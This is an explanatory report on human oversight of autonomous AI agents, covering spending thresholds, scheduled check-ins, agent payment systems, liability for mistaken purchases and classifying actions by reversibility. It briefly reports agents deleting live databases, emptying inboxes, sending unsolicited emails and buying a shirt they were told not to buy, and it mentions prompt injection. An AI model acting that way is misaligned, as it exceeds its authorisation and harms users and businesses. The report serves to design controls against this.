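# Spending Limits and Time-Based Hand-Offs for Autonomous AI Agents

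## Two ways to decide when a person steps in

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions through tools such as payment services, email or a command line. It can pay an invoice, order stock, delete a file or write to a customer while nobody is watching, so an organisation that runs one needs a rule for when a person must step in. Two kinds of rule are common. Spending limits hold any payment above a set value until a person approves it. Time-based hand-offs return control to a person after a set time or number of steps, such as two hours or fifty actions, whatever the agent is doing at that time.

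People use the word "agent" loosely. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, lists common features rather than giving a single definition. Agents plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. *Trustworthy agents*, an explainer from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that an agent works in a loop, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. The agent plans, acts, reads the result, adjusts and repeats until the task is done or it needs a person.

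Anthropic's 2024 developer guide, *Building effective agents*, also separates agents from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the sequence of steps beforehand. In a workflow, an engineer knows which step moves the money and can have a person step in there. An agent picks its own sequence, so nobody can list the steps in advance. A rule for bringing in a person has to depend on something else, such as what action the agent proposes or how long it has been running.

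### The loop inside an agent

A large language model, the kind behind chatbots, chooses each of the agent's actions, and an ordinary program around it, called the harness, carries them out. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe the loop between them roughly as follows. The harness sends the model its context, which is the task plus a record of every tool call so far and its result. The model outputs either another tool call or a signal that the task is complete. If it outputs a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the record and sends the updated record back to the model. The glossary in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes the cycle as gathering context, taking action and observing the outcome.

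A tool call is only text until the harness runs it. When a model outputs a call to an ordering tool, with a supplier, an item, a quantity and a price, it hasn't bought anything yet. The harness can therefore enforce a spending limit by checking the price before it runs the call and holding the order if the price is over the limit.

In an example from Anthropic, an employee asks Claude to file the receipts from a business trip. Claude transcribes each photo, pulls out the amount and the vendor, categorises the expense and submits it. If the company's system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, Claude might pause and ask whether to fetch the expense policy before trying again. The harness might also include an instruction to flag anything over a hundred dollars. Claude asks about the policy because it judges that it is missing something, whereas the hundred-dollar flag follows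 a rule that somebody wrote beforehand. If that rule is only a sentence in the model's instructions, the model can still overlook it. For higher-risk actions, IMDA suggests putting such limits into the surrounding software, where they hold whatever the model outputs.

There is good reason not to rely on the model's judgement alone. Tiffany and colleagues cite agents that emptied users' inboxes, deleted the live databases that businesses run on, and attacked outside infrastructure. An attacker can cause such failures by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. But agents also go wrong without an attacker. After getting a "not found" message, one web-browsing agent collected the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails.

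### Before an action, or after a stretch of work

A person can step in just before a particular action takes effect. A *value gate* suspends any action whose value is above a set limit, called the *threshold*, until a person approves it. Actions at or below the threshold proceed without approval. The person reviews each suspended action individually and can refuse it.

A rule can also bring in a person when a set time or number of steps runs out, whatever the agent is doing. This is called a *time-based hand-off*. The simplest kind is the *check-in*, a scheduled pause at which a person reviews the agent's work so far. Other kinds include execution delays, which leave time to cancel an action before it happens, and expiries, at which the agent's permission to act lapses.

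*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reports that production harnesses cap an agent's number of steps, running time and cost per step, because an agent without such caps can loop indefinitely and run up bills. Such a cap is a hand-off only if someone then examines the work and decides what happens next, rather than the run simply ending.

The same review by Zhou and colleagues sorts human oversight into approval before consequential actions, review of results afterwards, and escalation triggers, which let the agent run freely until a risk signal appears. A value gate is an escalation trigger whose risk signal is a number. It sits one level below full autonomy on IMDA's four-level scale of human involvement. At that level, the agent operates and a person approves only critical steps. IMDA's examples of these are deleting a database and making a payment above a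 predefined amount.

Check-ins resemble the "checkpoints" that Safin and Balta (2026) describe for agents in regulated settings in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*. A checkpoint is a pause at a fixed step of a workflow, and it happens however good the agent's output looks. A check-in is also unconditional, but it is triggered by elapsed time. Safin and Balta contrast the checkpoint with a pause that the agent itself starts, for instance when its confidence in an answer falls too low. Such pauses are useful, but they fail when the model is wrong and confident. Neither a value gate nor a check-in depends on the model detecting a problem.

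Employers have long applied both rules to people. Creighton University's *Approval Level Requirements* (1993) required an area vice president's signature on most purchases of $10,000 or more, and added another vice president's at $25,000 and the president's at $50,000. The Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Procurement Controls* also ties the level of approval to the purchase's dollar value. Purchasing software now enforces such limits, and Microsoft's *Use purchasing policies* gives an example with a limit of $500 for some pay grades and $5,000 for higher ones. For time-based review, FINRA's *3110. Supervision*, a rule for US brokerage firms, requires a review of the whole business at least once a year and a periodic examination of customer accounts.

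*Federal Internal Control Standards*, which the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) writes for federal agencies, divides controls into preventive and detective. A preventive control aims to avoid an unintended event, while a detective control aims to discover the event afterwards and correct it, so its usefulness depends on how quickly the correction comes. A value gate is preventive, but a check-in is mostly detective because most of the work under review has already taken effect by the time the person arrives. An execution delay is an exception among time-based rules, since the person can still cancel the action. GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first because they are generally more cost-effective and work well against fraud and improper payments. It is less clear that this ranking applies to agents, since a value gate can only stop an action that looks expensive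 on its own, and a person reviewing two hours of work may notice a pattern that no single action would reveal.

### A purchasing agent

Numbers make the comparison easier to follow. Suppose a company gives an agent the job of buying routine supplies, under these conditions:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Pace of work | 25 orders an hour, 8 hours a day |
| Typical order | about $60 |
| Normal spending | about $12,000 a day |
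| Threshold of the value gate | $500 per order |
| Cap on total spending | $15,000 a day |
| Check-in | every 2 hours |

The company and its figures are invented, but the arrangement resembles what IMDA and the signing-limit policies describe. At this pace the agent places 200 orders a day. If it proposes $58 of printer paper, the harness places the order at once because the price is below $500. If it proposes $740 of office chairs, the harness holds the order and sends a request to a manager. If the agent starts at nine in the morning, somebody reads through the list of its first fifty orders, worth around $3,000, at eleven.

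The threshold is a little more than eight times the typical order, so the manager may get no requests on an ordinary day. The $15,000 cap is a cumulative budget, a limit on the total that an agent may commit within a period. It leaves $3,000 above normal spending for a busy day. Of the three limits, only the check-in requires a person to read ordinary orders.

Purchasing also suits the purpose because mistakes are awkward to undo. Safin and Balta rank what agents can do on five levels, from reasoning over supplied text to taking actions that are costly to reverse, and they put payments on the top level. They also point out that whether an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who authorised it. A manager's approval may make the $740 order less likely to be a mistake, but it does not make the chairs easier to return.

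### Why the choice matters

The company could avoid setting any of these numbers by having someone approve every order. But at two minutes per order, approving 200 orders would take six hours and forty minutes of an eight-hour day, so the agent would save little of anyone's time. Anthropic argues more generally that an agent that stops at every possible question gives up most of the autonomy that makes it useful. IMDA, a public authority that doesn't sell agents, also considers continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale. The checks may also become less careful, because people tend to tune out requests when they see too many.

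Usage data suggest that people move away from approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed nearly a million tool calls made through the company's public API, along with sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. One likely reason, according to the paper, is that step-by-step approval becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. In Claude Code, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

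Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. That seems plausible, but it is limited evidence about how to supervise a purchasing agent. Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so some of the shift may just be users changing a setting they never liked. Software engineering also accounted for nearly half of the tool calls on the public interface. A programmer already at the screen can often restore an earlier version of a file, but nobody at the example company is watching the orders go out between nine and eleven.

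Approving nothing has the opposite problem. With no gate, cap or check-in, the only limits on a loss are the account balance and how fast the agent can order. An agent that misreads a pack of 12 as a single item will repeat the error at 25 orders an hour until somebody checks. Most agent actions are far less dangerous. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But Claude made those classifications from a limited view of each deployment, and 0.8% of a million calls is still about 8,000 irreversible actions.

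So the useful settings lie somewhere between the extremes, and somebody has to pick them. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can deliberately choose how much autonomy an agent has, though many people assume autonomy inevitably grows with capability. The example supports this in a small way. The company could run the same model with a threshold of $50 or $5,000, and with a check-in every ten minutes or once a week, and each combination would produce a very different agent.

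To choose well, a company has to answer harder questions. What is the "value" of an action that has no price, such as deleting a database or emailing every customer? How should a limit treat a hundred small orders that add up to a large one, or several agents that spend from the same account? How much can go wrong between two check-ins, and what happens if nobody answers a request for approval? How often does a person stop a wrong order that reaches them? Which mistakes would only the $500 gate catch, and which would only the two-hour check-in catch? What evidence could the company use to defend $500 and two hours over other numbers?

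## How a spending limit on a single action works

The example company's gate does little more than compare an order's price with $500. Real gates involve more steps, and how much protection an approval gives depends on the details. Stripe, a payments company, runs one for shoppers through Link, its consumer wallet. Stripe's developer guide, *Enable agents to spend*, describes the whole sequence.

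### From proposal to payment

The agent first creates a spend request containing an amount, a description of the purchase and, for an ordinary card payment, the seller's name and web address. The description must be at least 100 characters long because the customer will read it when deciding whether to approve the request. The agent can also attach an itemised bill. In one of Stripe's examples, an agent asks for $131 to buy running shoes, with $120 for the shoes and $11 for shipping. The customer judges the purchase largely from the agent's own description, which will probably contain the same mistake if the agent has misread the task.

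Software outside the agent then reads the request. Such software can allow the payment, refuse it, or suspend it until a person decides, and it can base that choice on the amount, the payee or the category of goods. Link has ceilings per transaction, per day and per 30 days, and it may restrict certain categories. It suspends any request that falls within these limits until the customer approves it.

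The customer gets a notification and approves or denies the request on Link's website or in its app. Link requires a passkey, a face scan or a fingerprint for this and does not accept a password. Otherwise an agent that had picked up the customer's password could approve its own requests. If the customer doesn't respond within 30 minutes, the request expires and nobody pays anything. (Link's help page gives 30 minutes in one answer and 10 in another. The agent's software stops checking for a reply after 10 minutes by default, which may explain the difference.)

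Once the customer approves, Link gives the agent a card number that works only once, so the agent can't use one approval for two purchases. If shipping costs more than expected, the agent has to submit the new total and the customer has to approve again. But the approval covers only the amount, so an agent could spend the $131 a customer approved for running shoes on sandals instead. Link tells customers they are responsible for whatever the agent buys, even if it is a different product from the one they saw.

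After the payment, Link adds the purchase to a log that the customer can read. Logs are more useful when they don't depend on the agent's own report of what it did. Fireblocks, which holds digital currency for companies, recommends comparing the transfer on the blockchain with the entry kept by the seller's payment service, neither of which comes from the agent.

If the connection drops, an agent may send the same request again, and without a safeguard the company could buy two sets of chairs. To prevent this, Stripe lets the agent attach a unique key to each intended purchase. When a second request arrives with the same key, Stripe returns its original response instead of opening a new request.

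### Why the limit has to sit outside the model

A model can overlook a spending limit that exists only in its instructions, and the card, the bank and the seller won't enforce it.

In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel describes a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The user may have connected the agent to the shop weeks earlier, and that permission is still active. The retailer receives a valid access token, a piece of data that proves the agent may use the account, and completes the sale. Only the agent's provider had the instruction not to buy. To be binding, a spending limit has to restrict the agent's payment method.

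Fireblocks does this by keeping the agent away from the private keys, the secret codes that authorise transfers. The agent must ask Fireblocks to sign each payment, and Fireblocks first checks the payment against the company's rules. The company can set a maximum per transaction, a list of permitted recipients and a threshold above which a person must approve. These rules still apply even if an attacker takes over the computer that runs the agent. The agent's own code has no spending limit. It can check whether the account holds enough money, but Fireblocks warns that a funded account will pay whatever the seller quotes unless a rule prevents it.

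The rules also need protection, because an employee who could raise the threshold alone could approve anything by raising it first. Fireblocks therefore advises companies to require two approvers for every change. It also recommends keeping little money in the agent's account, since the balance caps the loss if a rule is wrong. These blockchain transfers are irreversible, so a company can't count on getting the money back.

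Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, takes a similar approach to purchases that involve several companies. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, treats the agent as a potential attacker. Sellers and payment companies must verify purchases in deterministic code, meaning ordinary software that always gives the same answer for the same input. The screen where the user gives consent must not involve a language model either. This seems sensible, because text that misleads the shopping agent could also mislead a second model that checks its work.

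The check can go in the harness, close to the model, or further away, at the card issuer or the wallet. A company can program a check in the harness with details of the task, such as which department asked for the chairs. But that check fails if the agent finds another way to pay, for instance by typing a saved card number into a website. The card issuer or the wallet can block that payment because the money has to pass through it. However, the issuer usually knows only the amount and the payee, not what the user asked for. A company with a lot at stake would probably want both checks.

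### What payment systems offered in late 2026

Consumer wallets mostly set the threshold at zero, so a person approves every purchase. OpenAI launched a wallet of this kind in November 2026 for its personal agents, called dots, starting with US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the agent never gets the card details and every purchase requires a security check. The user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves with a fingerprint or face scan (Steele, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, 2026). Meta's personal agent, Muse, uses Link, where customers also approve the total of each transaction, according to Stripe.

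OpenAI plans to let users delegate more over time. Its partnership with Visa would let users set spending caps, restrict sellers and choose which purchases need approval (Axios, *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure*, June 2026). But Visa expects people to approve most agent purchases at first (Fortune, 2026).

It is unclear whether Link users can already set their own spending limits. When Stripe launched the wallet, Hill, a product manager at the company, wrote in *Giving agents the ability to pay* that customers had to review every request, but that Stripe planned to let them set spending limits and choose when an agent could act without approval. Link's product page, *Give your agent a wallet you control*, now offers customers the option to "approve a budget and let your agent handle the rest". But Link's help page still requires approval of every purchase, and the developer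 guide has no instructions for setting up a budget. Stripe sets the existing ceilings, which vary with the customer's purchases and the agent, and customers can't raise them. The safest assumption is that Link asks for approval every time.

This wallet's terms limit it to personal use, so the example company would need Stripe's agreement to use it. The company could instead use the business version that Hill describes, Issuing for agents, which lets a company issue cards to its agents and set permissions on each card.

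Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments, a service for developers, sets limits on a whole session instead of a value gate on each payment. Amazon Web Services (AWS) launched it in preview in May 2026, according to Constellation Research's *AWS launches Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* (2026). AWS's *Create a payment session* explains that every session has an expiry and can also have a budget. The sample code uses $100 and 60 minutes, which are examples, not defaults. AgentCore denies further payments once the money or the time runs out. Because the budget is cumulative, a $100 session allows a single mistaken payment of $90 as well as ninety payments of $1. A developer who wants a person to approve the $90 payment has to add that step.

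Fireblocks comes closest to the example company's gate, since it lets small payments through and sends large ones to a person's phone. It doesn't prescribe a threshold. The only figure it suggests is a maximum of about one dollar per transaction, for agents that buy data or computing in tiny amounts. Fireblocks rejects anything above that maximum without asking anyone.

*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of security for agents that handle money, distinguishes four levels of autonomy. At the second lowest, the agent makes certain types of payment within strict limits and people approve the exceptions, which is how a value gate works. The consumer wallets are below that level. *SoK* calls systems that need confirmation for every transaction "co-pilots" and doesn't count them as autonomous financial agents.

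### How signed mandates work

AP2 lets a user approve purchases in advance and then leave, through mandates, which are cryptographically signed digital documents. The signature lets a seller check who signed a mandate and whether anyone has altered it since. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay.

When the user is present, they see the final basket and sign both mandates. The seller has already signed the basket, and the mandates include its hash, a short code calculated from its contents. If the agent swaps the shoes for sandals, the code no longer matches and the seller must reject the order. So the approval applies to this basket from this seller at this price, which is much stricter than Link's approval of an amount.

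When the user is away, the process has more steps:

1. The user signs open mandates, which contain constraints in place of a finished basket.
2. The agent finds a product and signs a final mandate with its own key, which the open mandates name.
3. The seller and the payment companies check the purchase against every constraint that applies to them.
4. They accept or reject it and send back a signed receipt.

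According to the payments company Eco, the constraints in an open mandate can include permitted sellers and items, an amount range, a budget, a date range, and rules for repeat purchases. The example company could sign a mandate for toner at up to $500, from three named suppliers, by Friday. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish the task, but doesn't set a standard one. AP2 also forbids the agent to present an open mandate again unless the seller or payment company has rejected the previous attempt, so that the agent can't use one mandate for several baskets.

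A purchase that breaks a constraint is rejected. The agent can still ask the user to sign that particular basket, so a company could use AP2 to build a value gate by allowing orders up to $500 in advance and requiring a new signature for larger ones. It is less certain how many sellers would accept such mandates. In early 2026 Mao and colleagues described AP2 as a research proposal with no widely adopted reference implementation. Working groups at FIDO, an industry association for sign-in standards, are continuing to standardise it.

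### What a $500 gate catches

A value gate works well against a single large mistake. Suppose someone asks for one $60 carton of gloves and the agent enters 60 cartons. The order comes to $3,600, so the harness holds it and the manager has a chance to notice. If the agent enters eight cartons, the order comes to $480 and goes through without review. At this threshold, the gate holds a typical order only when an error makes it at least nine times its intended size.

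The gate does guarantee that no single payment above $500 leaves without a person's approval. (A series of small payments can still add up to a large loss, which is why the company also has a daily cap.) But this guarantee concerns price, and plenty of wrong purchases are cheap. These are some orders that the example company's agent might propose:

| Order | Amount the gate reads | Result | Did anyone authorise it? |
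|---|---|---|---|
| Printer paper from the usual supplier | $58 | Goes through | Yes |
| Office chairs that a department requested | $740 | Waits for the manager | Yes |
| 60 cartons of gloves instead of one | $3,600 | Waits for the manager | No |
| Eight cartons of gloves instead of one | $480 | Goes through | No |
| Software licence from a cheaper, unapproved seller | $410 | Goes through | No |
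| Subscription at $49 a month for a year | $49 | Goes through | No |

The manager takes a minute or two to review the order for chairs, which turns out to be fine. The manager never sees the last three orders, though each is *overreach*, an action that goes beyond what the user asked for or allowed.

### Why a limit isn't permission

PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) describes a situation in which a company approves a renewal with a named supplier, so a lower quote from another seller falls outside the approval. Suppose the company agreed to pay its usual supplier $480 for a licence and the agent finds it elsewhere for $410. Buying it would save $70, but nobody has checked whether the new seller is genuine, whether it has the right to sell the licence, or whether its contract meets the company's rules on data. A list of permitted payees, which both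 Fireblocks and AP2 support, would stop the order. But it wouldn't stop the agent from buying the wrong thing from a permitted supplier.

The subscription's twelve payments of $49 come to $588, which is above the $500 threshold, but the gate checks only the first payment. The company could fix this by having the gate multiply each payment by the number of payments the company can't cancel. The gate would then need the contract's minimum term, which ordinary payment requests may not include. Link's spend request, for example, has fields for the amount, items, tax and shipping but no dedicated field for a minimum term. Stripe also warns, in the agent terms of its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2026), that disconnecting an agent may not stop recurring payments the customer has already approved.

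In a study cited by PYMNTS, 61% of firms reserved real-time identity checks for high-value or high-risk payments. That is reasonable when the employee making small purchases knows the suppliers. An agent may lack that knowledge, so small payments deserve more suspicion than they used to.

In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) argues that an agent's permissions should record what the user wants as well as a price. Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who founded an AI company, gives the example of a rule against buying anything nonrefundable without asking. Software could apply that rule quite easily if sellers marked each item as refundable or not. A preference such as "close to the beach" is harder to apply because someone has to decide what counts as close.

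### Who pays when the agent buys the wrong thing

Wagman imagines an agent that plans a family holiday on a $5,000 budget. It books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and it accepts the airline agent's counteroffer, which leaves out checked bags. The agent is authorized to make every payment, and every seller delivers what it agreed to. The family still loses money, and Wagman says no rule determines whether the family, the agent's developer, the airline or the payment company should bear the loss.

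Payment companies have set out their own responsibility for an agent's mistakes by contract. Under Stripe's terms, a customer who connects an agent to Link authorises whatever it buys, including purchases that result from bugs, hallucinations or misread instructions, with an exception for Stripe's own technical failures. Stripe considers refunds case by case, but Link advises customers whose agent bought the wrong product to contact the agent's platform or return the item to the seller. Stripe's terms don't determine what the platform owes the customer.

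Some retailers have taken the same position. Target's terms hold the buyer responsible for an agent's purchases, although customers can still return goods, SlashGear reports. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that blaming users for everything an agent does ignores the agent's ability to act independently. For example, a user who asked for a $30 shirt didn't choose how the model would interpret the request. The retailer could reply that it didn't choose the model either and shipped exactly what the order contained. Both points seem fair to me as far as they go, which suggests that the agent's developer should bear more of the loss than these contracts imply.

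US law limits how far such contracts can go. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* discusses the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 states have adopted. Under it, an agent can probably make a binding purchase without human review. But an individual may be able to cancel the transaction if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error, and a company can't use its contract terms to override this rule.

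An approval screen therefore protects the seller as well as the buyer. A customer who saw the order and pressed "approve" had a chance to correct it, so they would find it harder to cancel later. A customer who saw no screen because the purchase was below the threshold may be in a better legal position. The example company shouldn't rely on this protection, because it is for individuals.

Signed mandates can resolve part of the dispute. If a user signs a mandate for a shirt under $30 and the agent pays $45, the records show that someone accepted a payment they should have rejected. If the user denies agreeing to any purchase, the signature is strong evidence against them. AP2 combines the mandates and receipts into a record of what the user and each company saw, but it doesn't define a procedure for resolving disputes.

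Suppose instead that the agent pays $28 for a shirt in the wrong size, and the mandate didn't specify a size. Every check succeeds, but the mandate proves only that the user agreed to a shirt under $30. Wagman points out that a signature can't prove that the agent interpreted the user's preferences correctly. Luitel proposes in Fortune that the provider keep the original request, translate it into limits that other companies can check, and show the user that translation before the agent starts. This would catch some misunderstandings early, but it would also make the user more responsible for any they missed.

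Wagman would settle the rest in advance, for example by assigning the loss to whichever party could have prevented it most easily. The card industry did something similar when it introduced chip cards. The party that hadn't adopted the chip bore certain counterfeit losses, which gave it a strong reason to upgrade. If an agent orders the wrong shirt size, the developer could probably have prevented the loss most easily by making the agent ask, but if the request was vague, it may have been easier for the user to write a clearer one.

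The AI AGENT Act, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records. It would also direct a federal standards agency to identify or develop ways to verify an agent's authority. Luitel notes that the bill would not expressly require records that connect the user's instruction to the final payment across every company involved. For now, the example company should assume in its budget that it will bear the loss from any unwanted order under $500 that the supplier delivered correctly and won't take back.

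## Valuing an action by what it could cost and whether it can be undone

The price on an order is often a poor guide to what a mistake would cost. A supplier may take back $1,000 of toner for a small fee, whereas a $1,000 transfer to the wrong account may be gone for good. Deleting a database has no price at all. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) proposes that the software supervising an agent charge each action its *residual loss*, the amount that remains lost after refunds, cancellation and recovery. (The proposal also totals these charges across all of an organisation's agents.)

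| Action | Price the gate reads | What recovery brings back | Residual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 order, cancellable for a 10% fee | $1,000 | $900 | $100 |
| $1,000 transfer that nobody can recall | $1,000 | Nothing | $1,000 |
| Deletion of a database with hourly backups | None | Everything up to the last backup | Up to an hour's work, plus downtime |

If the example company applied its $500 threshold to residual loss instead of price, the cancellable order would go through and the transfer would wait for the manager. For the database, the company would first have to estimate the loss from a deletion. Suppose re-entering an hour of records costs $300 in staff time, and restoring the backup stops purchasing for three hours at a cost of $200 an hour. The residual loss is then up to $900, so the gate would hold the deletion. If the agent can also delete the backups, the company could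 lose the whole database.

The $100 figure applies only if somebody notices the mistake while the supplier still accepts cancellations. If there is a one-in-ten chance that nobody does, the expected loss is 0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $1,000, or $190. A company that never reviews small orders should use the full price.

The cost of undoing an order also changes with time. In *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), who work at JPMorgan, give the example of a shopping agent for which every step costs 1 unit, except that returning a shipped item costs 10. Taking an item out of the cart costs 1. Undoing an order costs 3 before the item ships, because the agent must cancel, search for the item again and put it back in the cart. After shipping, it costs 12. These figures assume that the item stays available. If it keeps selling out, the agent may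 have to search any number of times, so the cost of undoing the order has no upper limit. They suggest human approval for actions whose cost of undoing has no acceptable limit.

They use the worst case, whereas *The Irreversibility Budget* uses the expected loss. The expected loss is an average, which is reasonable for toner because the company orders it so often that cheap and expensive mistakes even out. The worst case is safer for a database that the company must never lose.

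### Why a small order can carry a large loss

Financial options are contracts to buy or sell shares at a fixed price by a certain date, and a trader can lose far more on them than the amount on the order. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) describes an agent that sells someone the right to make it buy 100 shares at $100 each. For protection, the agent also buys the right to sell 100 shares at $95 each, and it collects $100 overall from the two trades. If the shares become worthless, it pays $10,000, recovers $9,500 and keeps the $100, so it loses $400. If it collects the same $100 without buying the protection, it can lose $9,900.

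Both orders bring in money, so a gate that checks the amount spent would let both through. An agent that sells the right to buy shares it doesn't own has no maximum loss, because the share price can rise without limit.

Wang and Saxena's October 2026 audit examined how well options-trading agents built on language models guard against such orders. Six GitHub searches returned 765 projects, of which 215 qualified. The researchers scored 26 systems in detail: eight interfaces that brokers offer to agents, two academic systems, seven open-source projects with at least 20 stars (a rough measure of popularity), and nine less popular projects chosen for their variety. They used public documents and code to score 18 safeguards for each system. A safeguard got full marks only if it worked outside the model and the agent couldn't switch it off.

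The "worst reachable loss" is the largest loss that a system's documented functions allow at their most permissive setting. An agent that only gives advice can't lose anything by itself. An agent that can only buy options can lose what it paid for them. One that sells options backed by cash or shares can end up with an unplanned holding of shares that are losing value, and one that sells options without backing can lose an unlimited amount.

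| What the audit found | Systems |
|---|---|
| Can trade without a mandatory human step | 17 of 26 |
| Need a person's approval for every order | 3 of 26 |
| Can reach an unlimited loss | 13 of 26 |
| Enforce a hard limit outside the model before each trade | 10 of the 22 that can place orders |
| Calculate and enforce a maximum loss | 4 of the 22 that can place orders |

In the other six systems, the model only gives advice or vetoes trades. The count of hard limits includes mandatory human confirmation as well as caps on size or loss.

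Neither a cap on order size nor customer approval prevents unlimited losses by itself. Four of the 13 systems that could reach an unlimited loss had a cap on order size, but such a cap doesn't restrict how much one contract can lose. Two brokers made customers approve every order, but their systems could still reach an unlimited loss. The order without the protection looks to the customer like a routine trade that brings in a little money. Wang and Saxena recommend that brokers calculate the maximum loss before accepting an order, show it on the approval screen, and reject the order if that loss is unlimited or above the account's cap.

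The counts describe what the systems can do. The researchers found no public report of an actual loss from an autonomous options agent. They had no independent second coder and used a language model to help score half of the systems.

### Classes for actions without a price

Estimating a residual loss for every email and file edit would take too long, so many designs sort actions into a few classes, such as reading, proposing a change, making a change and destroying something, and attach a rule to each. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) does this for agents that manage Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines. The rule also depends on whether the agent is working in development, staging (a test copy of the live system) or production (the live system).

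| Class of tool | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe (read) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose (draft a change) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews and applies the draft |
| Act (make a change) | Automatic | Notify a person | Needs approval |
| Destructive (delete) | Needs approval | Needs approval | Denied |

Nobody can approve a deletion in production through this route, so the agent has to draft the change for a person to apply. Podala Narasimha recommends a drafting version of every tool that makes changes, so that most changes have a reviewer and a history and can be undone.

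The software uses both the tool's name and the number in the call to set the rule, because the same tool can have very different effects. For example, a tool that changes how many copies of a program are running can add one copy or, if the number is zero, shut the service down. An approval covers only that exact call and then expires. The design seems sensible, but Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of how well it works.

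Other designs classify actions by how hard they are to undo. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) has only two classes, reversible and irreversible. An action is reversible if the software running the agent can restore the earlier state by itself from a recent copy. Sending an email, posting publicly or deleting a file from someone else's storage is irreversible. Two classes are easy to understand, but they put an order with a $100 cancellation fee in the same class as a transfer that nobody can recall.

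Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use five classes:

| Class | Default rule |
|---|---|
| No effect | Act |
| Restorable | Act, then notify a person |
| Compensable at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| Hard to recover | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Never act without a person |

The cancellable order belongs in the third class. An action counts as restorable only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent or its user can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An email to a customer fails the last condition even if the sender can delete it afterwards.

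*Revisable by Design* (2026), which uses four similar classes, points out that only better tools, not a better model, can move an action into a safer class. For example, a booking service could add a way to cancel.

Software can also score actions that have no price. In *AURA*, by Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), a language model rates an action on several dimensions, such as privacy and security, and the software takes a weighted average from 0 to 100. The sample settings approve scores below 30 automatically and send scores above 60 to a person. But an average can hide a serious problem. Suppose a company uses ten equally weighted dimensions, including irreversibility. If an action scores 1.0 on irreversibility and 0.1 on everything else, its total is 19 out of 100, and the software would approve it automatically. AURA also measures how uneven the ratings are, which would reveal the problem,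 but the sample cut-offs use only the average.

### How software assigns an action to a class

The simplest method is a list prepared in advance. Waghmare and Sufi published a list of 536 tools, drafted with AI help. Tool makers can also label their own tools. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets them mark a tool as read-only or destructive. When Waghmare and Sufi converted these marks into their five classes, the result differed from their list for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. The marks can't show that an action can be undone for a fee, and a dishonest maker could mark a destructive tool as read-only.

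A language model can label tools that nobody has classified yet. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with Claude Sonnet 5. The model read each tool's name, description and input format, then labelled what the tool could do, such as spend, send or delete. Three people had independently labelled the same tools. Yan used 20 tools to refine the instructions and tested the model on 100 others, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones.

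The model's labels matched the human labels on the main action for 90.0% of the unseen tools, but on the exact set of labels for only 69.0%. The exact set matters because one tool can do several things. If a tool cancels a booking and emails the customer, but the model labels it only "delete", rules about sending messages won't apply to it. Keyword matching did worse across all 120 tools, with 78.3% agreement on the main action and 43.3% on the exact set.

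Yan then simulated a rule that banned one type of action at a time. Using the model's labels, the rule let through 14% of the tools it should have stopped and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. Sending low-confidence labels to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. This helped only a little because the model was usually confident, even when wrong. The model also labelled ten difficult tools ten times each, and five of them got different action labels on different runs.

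Ordinary tools are probably easier than these, and newer models may do better. But the test didn't include tools with deliberately misleading descriptions, and Yan concludes that the labels aren't reliable enough to be the only protection. (Yan's experiment with users relied on labels checked by hand, so these errors didn't affect it.)

### When the same action is harder to undo

Even the best label for a tool can be wrong for a particular call, because how easily someone can undo an action depends on the circumstances. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. Text in a plain text box was restored in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three, so no single label for "close tab" would be right in every case.

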